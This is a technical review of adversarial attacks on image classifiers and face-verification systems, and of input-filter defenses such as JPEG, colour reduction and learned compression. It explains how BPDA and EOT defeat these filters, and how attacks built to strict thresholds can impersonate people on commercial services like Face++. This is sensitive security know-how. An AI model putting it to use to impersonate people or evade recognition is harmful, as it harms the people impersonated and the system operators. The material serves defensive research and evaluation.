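Most attacks follow gradients. A Gaussian blur doesn't prevent this, since it only multiplies and adds, but rounding is harder to attack this way. With 4 bits per colour channel, every pixel value from 94 to 110 becomes 102, so a tiny change to a pixel at 100 has no effect. The gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attack no direction to follow. The system then looks robust in tests, although a slightly larger change might still fool it.

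Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this an obfuscated gradient and get around it with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs each trial image through the real filter to get the system's actual output, but computes the gradient as if the filter were a smooth function that behaves similarly. For JPEG or colour reduction, the simplest such function returns the image unchanged. Each step is then slightly wrong, so the search may need more steps, but it still finds adversarial examples.

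A filter is only useful if its output looks much like its input, since otherwise the classifier loses accuracy on clean images. But this similarity also means an attacker can approximate the filter well by leaving it out.

Attacking a random filter requires a different method. If the system crops or resizes each image at random, a perturbation that works for one crop may fail for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over many random versions of the filter to find a perturbation that works for most of them. The attacker only needs to know the range of versions the system picks from, not which one it will pick.

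A successful search against JPEG produces a perturbation in the frequencies that compression keeps. *MetaCloak-JPEG* (2026) adds perturbations to people's photographs to stop others from training an image generator to make deepfakes of them, and compression can weaken this protection. When the search accounts for JPEG, it shifts the perturbation's energy into the low and middle frequencies.

### The dispute over feature squeezing

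To evade a feature-squeezing detector, an attacker has to make the model misclassify an image and keep the detection score below the alarm threshold. Xu and colleagues call this much harder than finding an ordinary adversarial example. However, the two requirements overlap, because the score stays low whenever the model gives the same wrong answer with similar confidence on the squeezed image.

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, searched for such images with an attack based on Carlini-Wagner (CW), which keeps the perturbation's L2 size small. They attacked colour reduction and median smoothing separately, then a detector that combined them. They succeeded on every image in all the cases below, so the cases are best compared by how large the perturbations had to be.

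| Average L2 size of the perturbation | No defense | Colour reduction | Median, 2 by 2 | Combined detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (1-bit colour) | 1.38 | 3.86 | 1.57 | 4.76 |
| CIFAR-10 (3-bit colour) | 0.214 | 0.945 | 0.205 | 0.601 |

Median smoothing barely increased the perturbation an attacker needed. Colour reduction increased it more, and on MNIST the combined detector required a perturbation about 23% larger than colour reduction alone did. On CIFAR-10, the combined detector seems easier to beat than colour reduction alone, which is odd because an image that evades the detector should usually fool the colour-reduced network too. The search against colour reduction probably didn't find the smallest perturbations that would work. All of these sizes are therefore upper limits on what an attacker needs.

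He et al. describe the perturbations as small on both datasets, but this is much more convincing for the CIFAR-10 photographs than for the MNIST digits. An L2 size of 0.601 on a CIFAR-10 image is equivalent to shifting every colour value by about 3 levels out of 255, while 4.76 on an MNIST digit is equivalent to turning 23 of its 784 pixels from black to white.

In the 2018 version of their paper, Xu and colleagues replied by running the attack against their own MNIST network and detector. They tested it on 100 digits with three attacker goals: any wrong class, the next class in order, and the class the network considered least likely.

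| Detector and attack | Any wrong class | Next class | Least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed detector, no limit on changes | 68% | 44% | 24% |
| Fixed detector, changes limited to 0.3 of the pixel range | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random cutoff, no limit | 17.0% | 16.2% | 7.6% |
| Random cutoff, attack allows for it, no limit | 46.5% | 34.5% | 28.5% |

Their main objection is that the attack has no limit on how much it can change a pixel. In the images from successful untargeted attacks, the most heavily altered pixel moved by 0.79 of the full range on average, and some digits were no longer recognisable. When they clipped the changes to 0.3, a common limit for MNIST, the attack almost never worked.

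That 1% is probably too favourable to the detector. The attack minimises L2 size, which doesn't rule out large changes to single pixels, and clipping those changes spoils a perturbation that was optimised as a whole. An attacker who had to stay within 0.3 would search within that limit from the start. The experiment shows that this attack fails under the limit, but not that other attacks would.

The choice of dataset also favours the detector. Xu and colleagues tested only MNIST because they lacked a suitable implementation of non-local smoothing for the photographs. Their MNIST threshold is 0.0029, so squeezing can move no more than about 0.15 percentage points of probability between classes without the image being flagged. He and colleagues had used a threshold of 0.3076, taken from an earlier version of the detector, which allows about 15 points. The CIFAR-10 threshold is 1.14, which allows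 57 points because the detector has to tolerate larger changes on clean photographs. This gives an adaptive attacker far more room than on MNIST, and a stricter limit on false alarms would raise the threshold further.

The random cutoff in the table is the point at which 1-bit rounding turns grey into black or white. The detector draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625, instead of always using 0.5. This cut the untargeted attack's success rate from 68% to 17%. Attacking three cutoffs at once (0.4, 0.5 and 0.6) raised it back to 46.5%, and when the target was the least likely class, the attack did slightly better than it had against the fixed detector. These attacks changed the images even more, with the most altered pixel shifting by an average of at least 0.89 of the pixel range.

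### Stronger settings of ordinary attacks

Sharma and Chen (2018), in *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, showed that an attacker may not need to search against the detector at all. They attacked the network alone, using the same networks, squeezers and thresholds as Xu and colleagues, but demanded more confident mistakes. Xu and colleagues had set CW's confidence parameter, κ, to 10. The untargeted results for the L2 version of CW were:

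| Dataset | κ | Attacks that evade the detector | Average largest change to a pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 8 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 19 levels |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 33 levels |
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 145 levels |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 192 levels |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 212 levels |

Feature squeezing caught every L2 CW image on CIFAR-10 in the original tests, but the first row shows 32% getting through. The original L2 CW attacks were all targeted, and targeted attacks also failed completely at this setting in Sharma and Chen's tests. The 32% is for untargeted attacks, in which the attacker accepts any wrong class.

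The basic iterative method (BIM) evaded the CIFAR-10 detector every time once it could change each pixel by about 18 levels, instead of the 2 or so in the original tests. EAD, an attack that combines CW's L2 penalty with a penalty on the sum of the absolute pixel changes, usually did better than CW at low confidence settings. On MNIST, EAD evaded the detector 95% of the time at κ = 30.

These attacks are non-adaptive by this report's definition, although Sharma and Chen raised the strength until the detector failed. They work for the same reason that large perturbations survive filters in general. The objection that the changes are visible still applies to MNIST, where the altered pixels move by more than half the range. It applies less to CIFAR-10, where Sharma and Chen judged the distortion minimal, though most of their successful settings exceed the 8-level pixel change that many benchmarks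 allow.

### JPEG and other input transformations

Shin and Song replaced JPEG's rounding with a smooth curve that stays within an eighth of a step of the true rounded value. This let them run standard attacks on the compression and the classifier together, and they tested the resulting images with ordinary JPEG software. The table shows the accuracy of a 50-layer ResNet on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with BIM changing each pixel by at most 3 levels.

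| Attack computed against | No JPEG | Quality 75 | Quality 50 | Quality 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (clean images) | 70.7% | 66.3% | 64.7% | 60.2% |
| Classifier alone | 0.2% | 9.5% | 30.4% | 44.2% |
| Classifier with quality 50 | 23.3% | 6.5% | 0.6% | 45.9% |
| All four versions together | 1.0% | 1.1% | 4.6% | 10.6% |

In the third row, an attack built for quality 50 does no better against quality 25 than an attack that ignores JPEG, so a defender might avoid such an attack by changing the setting. Changing the setting helps much less against the attack in the last row, where a single perturbation computed against all four versions works reasonably well on each of them. The L2 size of this perturbation is only about 8% larger than that of the attack on the classifier alone.

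The change is even bigger for targeted attacks. With a limit of 7 levels, an attack on the classifier alone reached its chosen class in 0.1% of cases after compression at quality 25, while the attack on all four versions reached it in 69.1%.

Athalye and colleagues tested a wider set of nine defenses, presented at the 2018 machine-learning conference ICLR as secure against attackers with full access. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks defeated six completely and one partially. The six included the transformations of Guo and colleagues, the strongest of which had kept accuracy above 60%. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against JPEG and colour reduction, EOT against random cropping, and both against total variance minimisation and quilting. At the smallest perturbation size that Guo and colleagues had considered, accuracy under the strongest defense fell to 0%, and the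 model classified every attacked image as the class the attacker had chosen.

Quilting's failure is the most surprising, because quilting replaces the attacker's pixels with patches from clean photographs. The attacker still influences which patches the system chooses, and can search for an image that exploits this.

Filters do little better against visible patches. Naseer and colleagues found that Xu and colleagues' median filter worked well against patches made without regard to it. When they used BPDA instead, the attacks succeeded 75% of the time against the median filter, 73% against JPEG and 83% against 3-bit colour, compared with 88% against no defense. Attacks succeeded only 18% of the time against their own method, which finds areas of intense fine detail and darkens them. This may overstate the method's strength, because their attack treated the filter as leaving the image almost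 unchanged. A stand-in that accounted for the darkening might have produced a stronger attack.

### Attackers who don't know the pipeline

A plain filter still works best against an attacker who doesn't know about it, and recent tests confirm that it does much worse against one who does. *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models* (Räber, Plesner and colleagues, 2025) compared JPEG at quality 25 with two neural-network compression methods, ELIC and HiFiC, on ten easy ImageNet classes. The attack, BIM, could change each pixel by up to 8 levels.

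| Filter | ResNet, attack ignores filter | ResNet, attack includes filter | Transformer, attack ignores filter | Transformer, attack includes filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | – | 1% | – |
| JPEG | 98% | 21% | 56% | 4% |
| ELIC | 98% | 28% | 97% | 20% |
| HiFiC | 96% | 20% | 98% | 8% |

Against attacks that ignore the filter, learned compression protects the transformer much better than JPEG does, but all three filters lose most of their value when the attack includes them. A defender who relies on the higher figures assumes that attackers will not guess the pipeline. Shin and Song's work suggests that attackers don't have to guess it exactly, since one perturbation can work across several JPEG settings and also without JPEG.

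### Randomness

A random filter's draw is something like a secret key, because the attacker can't know it in advance. How much this helps depends on how different the possible draws are. Athalye and colleagues examined a defense that resizes each image at random and pads it with a random border. Its inventors had reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack and described an attack that accounted for many more random choices as computationally impossible. EOT reduced accuracy to 0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it fooled the classifier in all ten trials.

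Tests of random defenses are also easy to misread. Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, such as a one-step attack that beats an iterative one. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defenses that inject random noise into the network. It warns that researchers had begun to treat the absence of these signs as proof of robustness, although a defense can show none of them and still depend on obfuscated gradients.

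Some uncertainty remains about defenses that use more randomness. Athalye and colleagues note that the quilting defense may be stronger if the attacker lacks full information about the process. SHIELD picks a JPEG quality at random for each small block, so it has far more possible outcomes than the four versions that Shin and Song attacked together. Their result suggests that an attacker could probably average over those outcomes, but it doesn't show how large the perturbation would have to be.

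### Combining filters with adversarial training

Xu and colleagues found that combining a filter with adversarial training can work better than either alone. On MNIST, when the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.4 of the pixel range, accuracy was 87.6% with 1-bit rounding alone, 14.8% with adversarial training alone, and 94.2% with both. The attack did not take the rounding into account.

Thermometer encoding, one of the nine ICLR defenses, did much worse under an adaptive attack. It replaces each pixel value with a coarse list of ones and zeros, much like colour reduction. Combined with adversarial training, it had reached 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against changes of up to 8 levels, but BPDA reduced that to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding, as done by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy at the same limit, and Athalye and colleagues could not break it. They suggest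 that the thermometer network did worse because it was trained against a weaker attack. A filter that obstructs gradients can therefore make adversarial training less effective by keeping stronger attacks out of the training data.

### Learned purification

A purifier is a model trained to turn an adversarial image back into a natural-looking one. PixelDefend, an early example, uses an image generator to find a more probable image close to its input. The PixelDefend paper reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and BPDA reduced this to 9%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network did not make the network more robust. Defense-GAN, which uses a similar idea, held up better. The attack by Athalye and colleagues succeeded on only 45% of MNIST digits.

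*Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest recent evidence for purification. The same group re-examined learned compression with stronger attacks and found that the realism of the output matters. A realistic compressor discards the exact texture of a tree's leaves, for example, and generates plausible leaves in its place. MRIC and CRDR are learned compressors with adjustable realism, so the researchers could vary it within a single model. The table shows a ResNet's accuracy on ImageNet under the most effective adaptive attack they found.

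| Compression | Up to 4 levels | Up to 8 levels | Up to 16 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 5.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| ELIC | 16.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| CRDR, low realism | 16.3% | 8.6% | 4.1% |
| CRDR, high realism | 34.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| MRIC, low realism | 26.7% | 12.2% | 2.9% |
| MRIC, high realism | 39.0% | 21.1% | 6.4% |

JPEG is almost useless here, while the realistic compressors keep some accuracy at 4 and 8 levels. Räber and colleagues argue that obfuscated gradients don't explain the difference, partly because attacks that used a separately trained network as the stand-in met the same resistance. But their attacks normally ran for only 10 steps, whereas Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000, and they tried only one kind of attack on MRIC. An attacker who ran more steps might do considerably better, so these accuracy figures are best read as upper limits.

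Purifiers built on diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, remain harder to judge. Räber and colleagues left them out because testing them at scale takes too much computation, though that protects a defense only until someone is willing to run the attack. They recount that one group broke a well-known diffusion purifier and proposed an improved version, but tested it only with the attack that had broken the original, not with one designed for the new version.

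## Why attacks built for a strict face-verification threshold can survive preprocessing

An attacker can sometimes get an image past a filter, even without knowing the filter exists, by making the image fool the network more strongly than necessary. Sharma and Chen did this with classifiers by requiring higher confidence in the wrong label. In face verification, an attacker can do it by moving a face's embedding much closer to the target's than the threshold requires.

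JPEG compression, blurring and colour reduction undo most Carlini-Wagner (CW) attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Qiu and colleagues found that the same filters left face verifiers vulnerable to attacks built for a very low false-accept rate (FAR). These attacks probably have enough margin in distance to withstand the filtering, but this is an inference from the paper's other results, not one of its findings.

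### Editing a face until it matches someone else

Qiu and colleagues' SemanticAdv attack starts with photographs of two people and edits the first person's photograph until a verifier accepts it as the second person. It uses StarGAN, an image generator that can redraw a face with one attribute changed, such as paler skin or added glasses. The researchers retrained StarGAN on 17 attributes that leave a person's identity intact.

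An ordinary edit of this kind almost never fools a verifier. Even with 17 edits to choose from, at most 0.31% of the faces matched their target at a FAR of 0.1%. The attack works because of how it mixes the edited and unedited faces. StarGAN turns a photograph into a feature map, which is a grid of numbers describing the picture, and then turns the map back into a photograph. SemanticAdv computes one map with the original attributes c and another with the changed attributes c′, and blends them:

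$$f^{adv} = \alpha \odot E(x, c) + (1-\alpha) \odot E(x, c')$$

E is the half of the generator that produces the map, and α holds a separate weight between 0 and 1 for every number in the map (⊙ multiplies matching entries). The map has 512 channels of 28 by 28 numbers, so the attacker can adjust 401,408 weights, more than ten times the number of colour values in the 112 by 112 photograph. A SemanticAdv image may look like a change of makeup, but these weights let the attacker tune it as finely as a pixel-level attack. Against a 101-layer network, the attack succeeded every time with separate weights, compared with 0.08% of the time when a single weight controlled the whole edit.

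Qiu and colleagues attacked four ResNet face verifiers, which had 50 or 101 layers and were trained with either a softmax or a cosine loss. They used faces of 1,280 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. For each pair of people, CW produced one adversarial image and SemanticAdv produced 17, one per edited attribute. Without a defense, the CW image and at least one of the 17 SemanticAdv images succeeded for every pair.

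Single edits succeeded less often at strict thresholds. Against the 101-layer softmax network, the average success rate over the 17 attributes fell from 99.3% at a FAR of 0.1% to 76.6% at 0.01%. Edits to colour or to the whole face, such as pale skin, worked better than edits to local shape, such as a slightly open mouth.

### Generation and test thresholds

The attack adjusts its weights to minimise

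$$\max\big(\kappa,\ D(x^{adv}, x^{tgt})\big) + \lambda L_{smooth}$$

D is the distance between the embeddings of the edited face and the target's face, and the second term discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring weights. The generation threshold κ is the distance the attack is set to reach, and is unrelated to the confidence setting κ in CW. Once D has fallen to κ, bringing the embeddings closer together no longer lowers the loss.

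The test threshold is the distance below which the verifier accepts a pair. The two thresholds can differ, because the attacker chooses the first and the operator chooses the second. Qiu and colleagues label both by the FAR that they correspond to, as G-FPR for generation and T-FPR for testing. For the 101-layer softmax network, a generation threshold of 1.24 corresponds to a FAR of 0.1% and 0.60 to a FAR of 0.01%. They also used 0.30, which they describe only as below 0.01%. (The text of an early version swaps the first two distances, but its table has them in this order.)

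An attack with a "small G-FPR" therefore ends up very close to its target. The label can mislead, because the false-positive rate belongs to the verifier whose threshold the attack uses, not to the attack itself.

These distances are probably squared, as in the formula that Yang and colleagues use, although the paper calls them normalised L2 distances. One cosine-trained network has a threshold of 1.469 at a FAR of 0.1%. If that distance were unsquared, the verifier would accept pairs with a cosine similarity as low as −0.08, which would include most strangers, because unrelated faces usually have a similarity near zero. On the squared scale, the thresholds of 1.24, 0.60 and 0.30 correspond to cosine similarities of about 0.38, 0.70 and 0.85.

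### How the filters did

Qiu and colleagues tested three filters at one setting each. They reduced colour depth from 8 bits per channel to 4, blurred with a 3 by 3 Gaussian kernel of standard deviation 1, and compressed with JPEG at a "compression ratio" of 0.75, which probably means quality 75. They use "feature squeezing" to mean only the colour reduction, not the detector. Their description does not indicate that either attack took the filters into account, so the test appears to be non-adaptive.

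Qiu and colleagues show the results in a chart and describe them only in general terms. Both CW and SemanticAdv had high success rates against the filters at a test FAR of 0.1%, and SemanticAdv did slightly better than CW at 0.01%. They conclude that defenses effective against CW on ImageNet classifiers are "still vulnerable in the face verification system with small G-FPR".

SemanticAdv's small advantage may come from how its successes are counted. The SemanticAdv paper generally counts a success for its attack if any of 17 images works, while CW has only one image. If the chart uses the same rule, SemanticAdv had 17 chances to survive each filter. Its broader edits may also survive better because mild blurring or JPEG compression preserves gradual changes across an image, but the chart can't separate the two explanations.

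Two other defenses also performed poorly. AMI, a detector that relies on neurons linked to facial attributes, caught 8% of SemanticAdv images and 12% of CW images at a 10% false-alarm rate, about as many as random flagging would catch. After adversarial training, which covered only pixel-level attacks, a classifier that distinguishes ten people's faces was 46.7% accurate against projected gradient descent (PGD) but only 10% accurate against SemanticAdv. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of only 30 images.

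### Distance to spare

Suppose an impersonation attack brings a face to a distance κ from the target, and a filter then raises the distance by d. If the test threshold is δ, the verifier still accepts the face when

$$\kappa + d < \delta$$

The attack can therefore tolerate an increase of up to δ − κ, which is its margin. An attack built to 0.30 and judged at 1.24 has a margin of 0.94. An attack built exactly to the test threshold has no margin, so even a very weak filter should defeat it if it moves the face away from the target at all.

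The further an attack has moved a face, the further a filter may also move it back. Two unrelated faces start at a squared distance of about 2. If a filter undoes a share r of the attack's progress, then d = r(2 − κ), and the filter stops the impersonation only if r is greater than (δ − κ)/(2 − κ). The table applies this to the thresholds of the 101-layer softmax network.

| Attack built to | Judged at | Margin | Share of the attack's progress a filter must undo |
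|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 1.24 | 0 | any |
| 0.60 | 1.24 | 0.64 | 46% |
| 0.30 | 1.24 | 0.94 | 55% |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | any |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 18% |

The last column assumes that a filter undoes the same share of every attack, which is surely too simple. Still, it shows why generating attacks against a stricter threshold should help the attacker, even if the filter removes more distance from stronger attacks.

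Filters also correct a classifier's output more easily after a minimal attack than after one that overshoots. If the margin account is right, face verification is not unusually hard to protect with filters. The earlier ImageNet tests used attacks with little or no margin, while a face attack built to a strict threshold has a large one.

A detector might still catch an attack that has enough margin to survive filtering. Feature squeezing for faces could compare an image's embeddings before and after filtering and raise an alarm when they are far apart. That distance may be large even when the filtered face stays within the acceptance threshold. Qiu and colleagues used squeezing only as a filter, so their tests leave this possibility open.

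### The defense test may have had no margin

The margin account is hard to reconcile with Qiu and colleagues' statement about the defense test that "the same G-FPR and T-FPR are used for evaluation". The natural reading is that they built each attack to exactly the threshold they later used to judge it. The margin would then be zero, and the filters should have stopped most of the attacks, but both attacks did well at a FAR of 0.1%.

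The sentence probably means that the generation and test rates were equal, since the paper uses "the same FPRs" that way elsewhere. It could also mean that CW and SemanticAdv were compared at the same pair of settings, with the generation threshold stricter than the test threshold. That reading would fit the margin account and explain why the conclusion singles out a small G-FPR.

If the thresholds were equal, the attacks must have had some other protection. They may have overshot κ, since the optimiser's steps, though limited in size, are large enough to take a face well below it before the loss goes flat. The paper doesn't report the distribution of final distances. An overshoot of 0.1 would let an attack judged at 1.24 survive a filter that undoes up to 12% of its progress, but an attack judged at 0.60 would survive a filter that undoes only up to 7%. These filters may also have barely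 moved the faces, or moved some of them closer to the target.

The defense test therefore can't confirm the margin account. A direct test would build attacks to several distances, apply each filter, and record how far each face moved. It would also vary the generation threshold while keeping the test threshold fixed. Qiu and colleagues did something similar when they measured transfer, but they changed the network instead of filtering the image.

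### What happens when the network changes

Testing an adversarial image on a second network disturbs the attack, because that network places the same face at a somewhat different distance from the target. If a margin protects against disturbances in general, attacks built to a stricter threshold should transfer better.

Qiu and colleagues took successful attacks on the 101-layer softmax network and tried them on the other three verifiers, using a test FAR of 0.1% throughout.

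| Verifier tested | Its threshold | CW built to 1.24 | CW built to 0.60 | SemanticAdv built to 1.24 | SemanticAdv built to 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax | 1.181 | 3.2% | 53.0% | 10.8% | 86.2% |
| ResNet-50, cosine | 1.447 | 7.9% | 57.9% | 20.2% | 83.7% |
| ResNet-101, cosine | 1.469 | 8.0% | 61.7% | 23.6% | 88.8% |

Tightening the generation threshold to require a closer match raised CW's success on the 50-layer softmax network from 3.2% to 53.0%, and SemanticAdv's from 10.8% to 86.2%. CW is an ordinary pixel-level attack, so its greater durability shows that the effect doesn't depend on editing hair or glasses.

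The first row also has the lowest success rates for attacks built to a distance of 1.24. Its threshold of 1.181 is slightly stricter than that distance, so the attacks started just outside it, while they started about 0.2 inside the thresholds of the two cosine-trained networks. This comparison is rough because distances from different networks aren't on quite the same scale.

Qiu and colleagues also tested SemanticAdv images built for a FAR of 0.01% at that same FAR. The success rate then fell from 86.2% to 0.5% on the 50-layer softmax network and to zero on both cosine-trained networks. Building an attack for a strict threshold is therefore not enough unless the test threshold is looser than the one used for generation.

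These rates roughly indicate the size of the disturbance. The 50-layer softmax network has a threshold of 0.657 at a FAR of 0.01%. Almost no transferred face came within that distance of the target, but 86.2% came within 1.181. If the faces started at about 0.60 on the original network, most moved between 0.06 and 0.58 away from the target. A shift of that size would defeat an attack with no margin but not one with a margin of 0.64.

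Switching to another network affects an attack differently from JPEG compression or blurring, because a filter removes particular parts of the perturbation, while a second network may respond to other parts of it. The transfer results support the general idea that an attack is more likely to survive changes if it clears the threshold by a wide margin, but they don't show how much of that margin a given filter removes.

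### Commercial verifiers and the two thresholds

The same pattern appeared on Face++ and AliYun, two commercial face-verification services whose networks the attackers had not seen. Qiu and colleagues built the images against their own 101-layer softmax network and submitted them without first probing the services. The Face++ results were:

| Attack built to | CW, test FAR 0.1% | CW, test FAR 0.01% | SemanticAdv, test FAR 0.1% | SemanticAdv, test FAR 0.01% |
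|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.24 | 9.18% | 2.04% | 20.00% | 4.10% |
| 0.60 | 28.57% | 10.17% | 58.25% | 31.44% |
| 0.30 | 37.24% | 20.41% | 67.69% | 48.21% |

Attack success rises down every column because attacks generated against a stricter threshold have more margin. Success falls when the test FAR is tightened from 0.1% to 0.01%, which reduces that margin. SemanticAdv's best result drops from 67.69% to 48.21% when only the service's threshold changes. The claim that filters fail "at low false-positive rates" therefore makes sense only if the low rate is the one used to generate the attack.

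AliYun was harder to fool, but SemanticAdv's success at a test FAR of 0.1% also rose there, from 4% to 24% and then 36.5%, as the generation threshold tightened. On a third service, Microsoft Azure, it rose from 0% to 5.7% and then 15.6%.

The published percentages are consistent with samples of about 195 images for Face++ and 200 for AliYun. The jump from attacks built to 1.24 to those built to 0.60 is much too large to be chance, but the smaller gain from 0.60 to 0.30 is less certain. The services' stated error rates may not hold for these photographs. At a stated FAR of 0.1%, Face++ matched 2.04% of the unaltered faces to their targets, or about four matches when fewer than one would be expected.

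Margin doesn't explain all the differences between attacks. On Face++ at a FAR of 0.1%, CW succeeded 37.24% of the time and SemanticAdv 67.69%. MI-FGSM, an iterative pixel-level attack designed to transfer, reached 53.89% while changing each pixel by at most 8 levels. CW reached 47.45% when applied to faces that StarGAN had already edited. SemanticAdv therefore benefits from choosing the edit and the perturbation together, but a pixel-level attack can close much of the gap with a better optimisation method.

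### Dodging benefits from a strict verifier

For dodging, the inequality reverses, because a filter that undoes part of the attack moves the face back toward its owner's reference photograph. If the attack raises the distance to κ and the filter reduces it by d, dodging succeeds when κ − d is above the threshold δ. An attack that reaches a distance of 1.24 has no margin on a verifier with a threshold of 1.24, but a margin of 0.64 on one with a threshold of 0.60.

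Dodging attacks should therefore succeed more often as the verifier gets stricter. *How Private is Private?* (Wei, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this for face de-identification, in which people alter their own photographs so that recognition systems can't identify them. The researchers applied 12 methods to 99,928 photographs and counted how often a verifier failed to match the altered image with its original. The table includes MI-FGSM and two methods that add adversarial perturbations for privacy, TIP-IM and Chameleon. ArcFace and AdaFace are face-recognition networks, and "combined" means the pooled scores of these two and a third network.

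| Method and verifier | FAR 1% | FAR 0.1% | FAR 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM against ArcFace | 93.0% | 97.0% | 98.7% |
| TIP-IM against AdaFace | 75.9% | 86.8% | 93.3% |
| TIP-IM, combined | 85.6% | 93.0% | 96.7% |
| Chameleon, combined | 18.8% | 27.0% | 35.1% |
| MI-FGSM, combined | 7.7% | 8.0% | 8.4% |

Every attack in the table succeeds more often at stricter thresholds. ArcFace recognised 7% of the TIP-IM images at a FAR of 1%, but only 1.3% at 0.01%. The gain is tiny for MI-FGSM, presumably because few of its images lie near the thresholds.

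These rates may understate how easy dodging is. Wei and colleagues compared each altered image with the photograph it was made from, so the distance started at zero. A real system would usually compare it with a different photograph of the same person. Differences in age, lighting and pose would already put some distance between the two, so the attack would have less to add to reach the threshold.

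An operator who tightens the threshold to stop impostors therefore makes evasion easier. That may be acceptable for unlocking a phone, where the owner wants the match to succeed. In a system that searches for people on a watch list, a strict threshold helps those people avoid being found and makes their image alterations more likely to survive a filter.

### How much rests on one study

The claim that a strict generation threshold helps attacks survive preprocessing depends on a single test of three filters at fixed settings. Stronger filters would probably have stopped more attacks, as they did on ImageNet when the attacks overshot. But a stronger filter also reduces the differences between clean faces, and a defender would need to reset the acceptance threshold using filtered images. Qiu and colleagues don't mention doing this, so a properly tuned defense might do better or worse than theirs.

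Their verifiers are also old, and the distances don't carry over directly to newer ones. On the 101-layer softmax network, tightening the FAR from 0.1% to 0.01% lowers the threshold by 0.65. Wei and colleagues set their thresholds with 3 million pairs of different people, and the same tightening raised the required cosine similarity for their combined score only from 0.247 to 0.316, a change of about 0.14 in squared distance. An attack built for a FAR of 0.01% and judged at 0.1% would have a much smaller margin on such a system. The gap in the older study may be larger partly because so few pairs determine a threshold at a FAR of 0.01%.

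An attacker doesn't have to use one of the operator's thresholds, though. With access to a suitable network, the attacker can aim for whatever distance gives enough margin, limited by how much visible damage to the photograph is acceptable. Qiu and colleagues showed people an original and an altered face for two seconds and asked which looked more reasonable. If the two were indistinguishable, people would choose the altered face half the time. They chose SemanticAdv images 45.4% of the time when the attack was built for a FAR of 0.1%, and 39.1% when it was built for a FAR below 0.01%. They chose CW images built for the stricter setting 30.3% of the time.

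## What other tests on face-recognition systems show

Four other studies measure how well attacks on face recognition work when a system first compresses, blurs, resizes or crops the image. None repeats the SemanticAdv experiment. One supports its conclusion that JPEG and colour reduction protect a face verifier poorly. Another comes close to testing the margin account directly, which the SemanticAdv paper does not do, but that study used a false-accept rate (FAR) of 1%, 10 to 100 times higher than the rates in the SemanticAdv paper.

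### How much harder JPEG makes an attack

Most tests fix the size of a perturbation and count how often it works. In their RobFR benchmark, Yang and colleagues instead searched for the smallest perturbation that fooled the verifier on each pair of faces, and reported the median size. They tested JPEG, bit-depth reduction and a defense that resizes the image at random and pads it. For comparison, they tested adversarially trained networks, including some trained with a variant called TRADES.

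The table gives perturbation sizes in levels on the 0 to 255 scale, with dodging first and impersonation second. The Carlini-Wagner (CW) column shows the root-mean-square change per pixel value, and the basic iterative method (BIM) column shows the largest change to any value.

| Defense | Accuracy on clean pairs | CW | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (range over 15 networks) | 98.2–99.7% | 0.54–0.85 / 0.39–0.71 | 1.06–1.78 / 0.77–1.41 |
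| JPEG | 99.6% | 0.75 / 0.67 | 2.77 / 2.23 |
| Fewer bits per colour | 99.6% | 0.78 / 0.74 | 2.00 / 1.12 |
| Random resizing and padding | 99.4% | 1.86 / 2.02 | 4.56 / 4.77 |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 91.3% | 2.06 / 2.14 | 10.34 / 10.23 |
| Adversarial training with TRADES | 91.0% | 2.38 / 2.51 | 10.59 / 10.30 |

Against CW, a verifier with JPEG is no harder to fool than some of the undefended networks. JPEG undid nearly every CW attack on ImageNet, but those attacks stopped as soon as they changed the label. RobFR measures how much more an attacker would have to change the image to fool the verifier despite JPEG, and the extra change needed seems to be very small.

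The comparison is rough because the paper doesn't report which network the filters were added to or whether the attacks took the filters into account. The second omission matters most for random resizing and padding, which did far better than JPEG and almost matched adversarial training against CW. A defense of the same design kept no accuracy on ImageNet once the attacker averaged over its random choices, so the figures for resizing and padding here may be much too high.

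Adversarial training gave the most protection against BIM, but accuracy on clean faces fell to about 91%. The filters barely reduced clean accuracy. However, Yang and colleagues set each threshold to maximize accuracy on the test pairs themselves, not to meet a chosen FAR. With JPEG, an accuracy of 99.6% on 6,000 pairs means about 24 errors. The FAR could be anywhere from zero, if none of these were false accepts, to 0.8%, if all were. The benchmark therefore doesn't measure how much JPEG degrades recognition at a FAR of 0.1% or 0.01%.

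### Impostors and rightful owners

In a master's thesis from the University of Turku, *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, Mahmoudifar (2026) tested filters closer to those in the SemanticAdv paper: JPEG compression, Gaussian blur, median filtering and bit-depth reduction. The verifier combined a standard face detector with a network trained on VGGFace2, a large collection of face photographs.

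The attacks were two white-box methods, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD). They altered one photograph in each pair after the system had cropped and aligned the face. They aimed to make the system reject pairs showing the same person (dodging) and accept pairs showing different people (impersonation).

PGD did more damage than FGSM, and attacks succeeded more often on pairs of strangers (impersonation) than on same-person pairs (dodging). Impersonation was also easier than dodging for CW on most of the undefended networks in RobFR.

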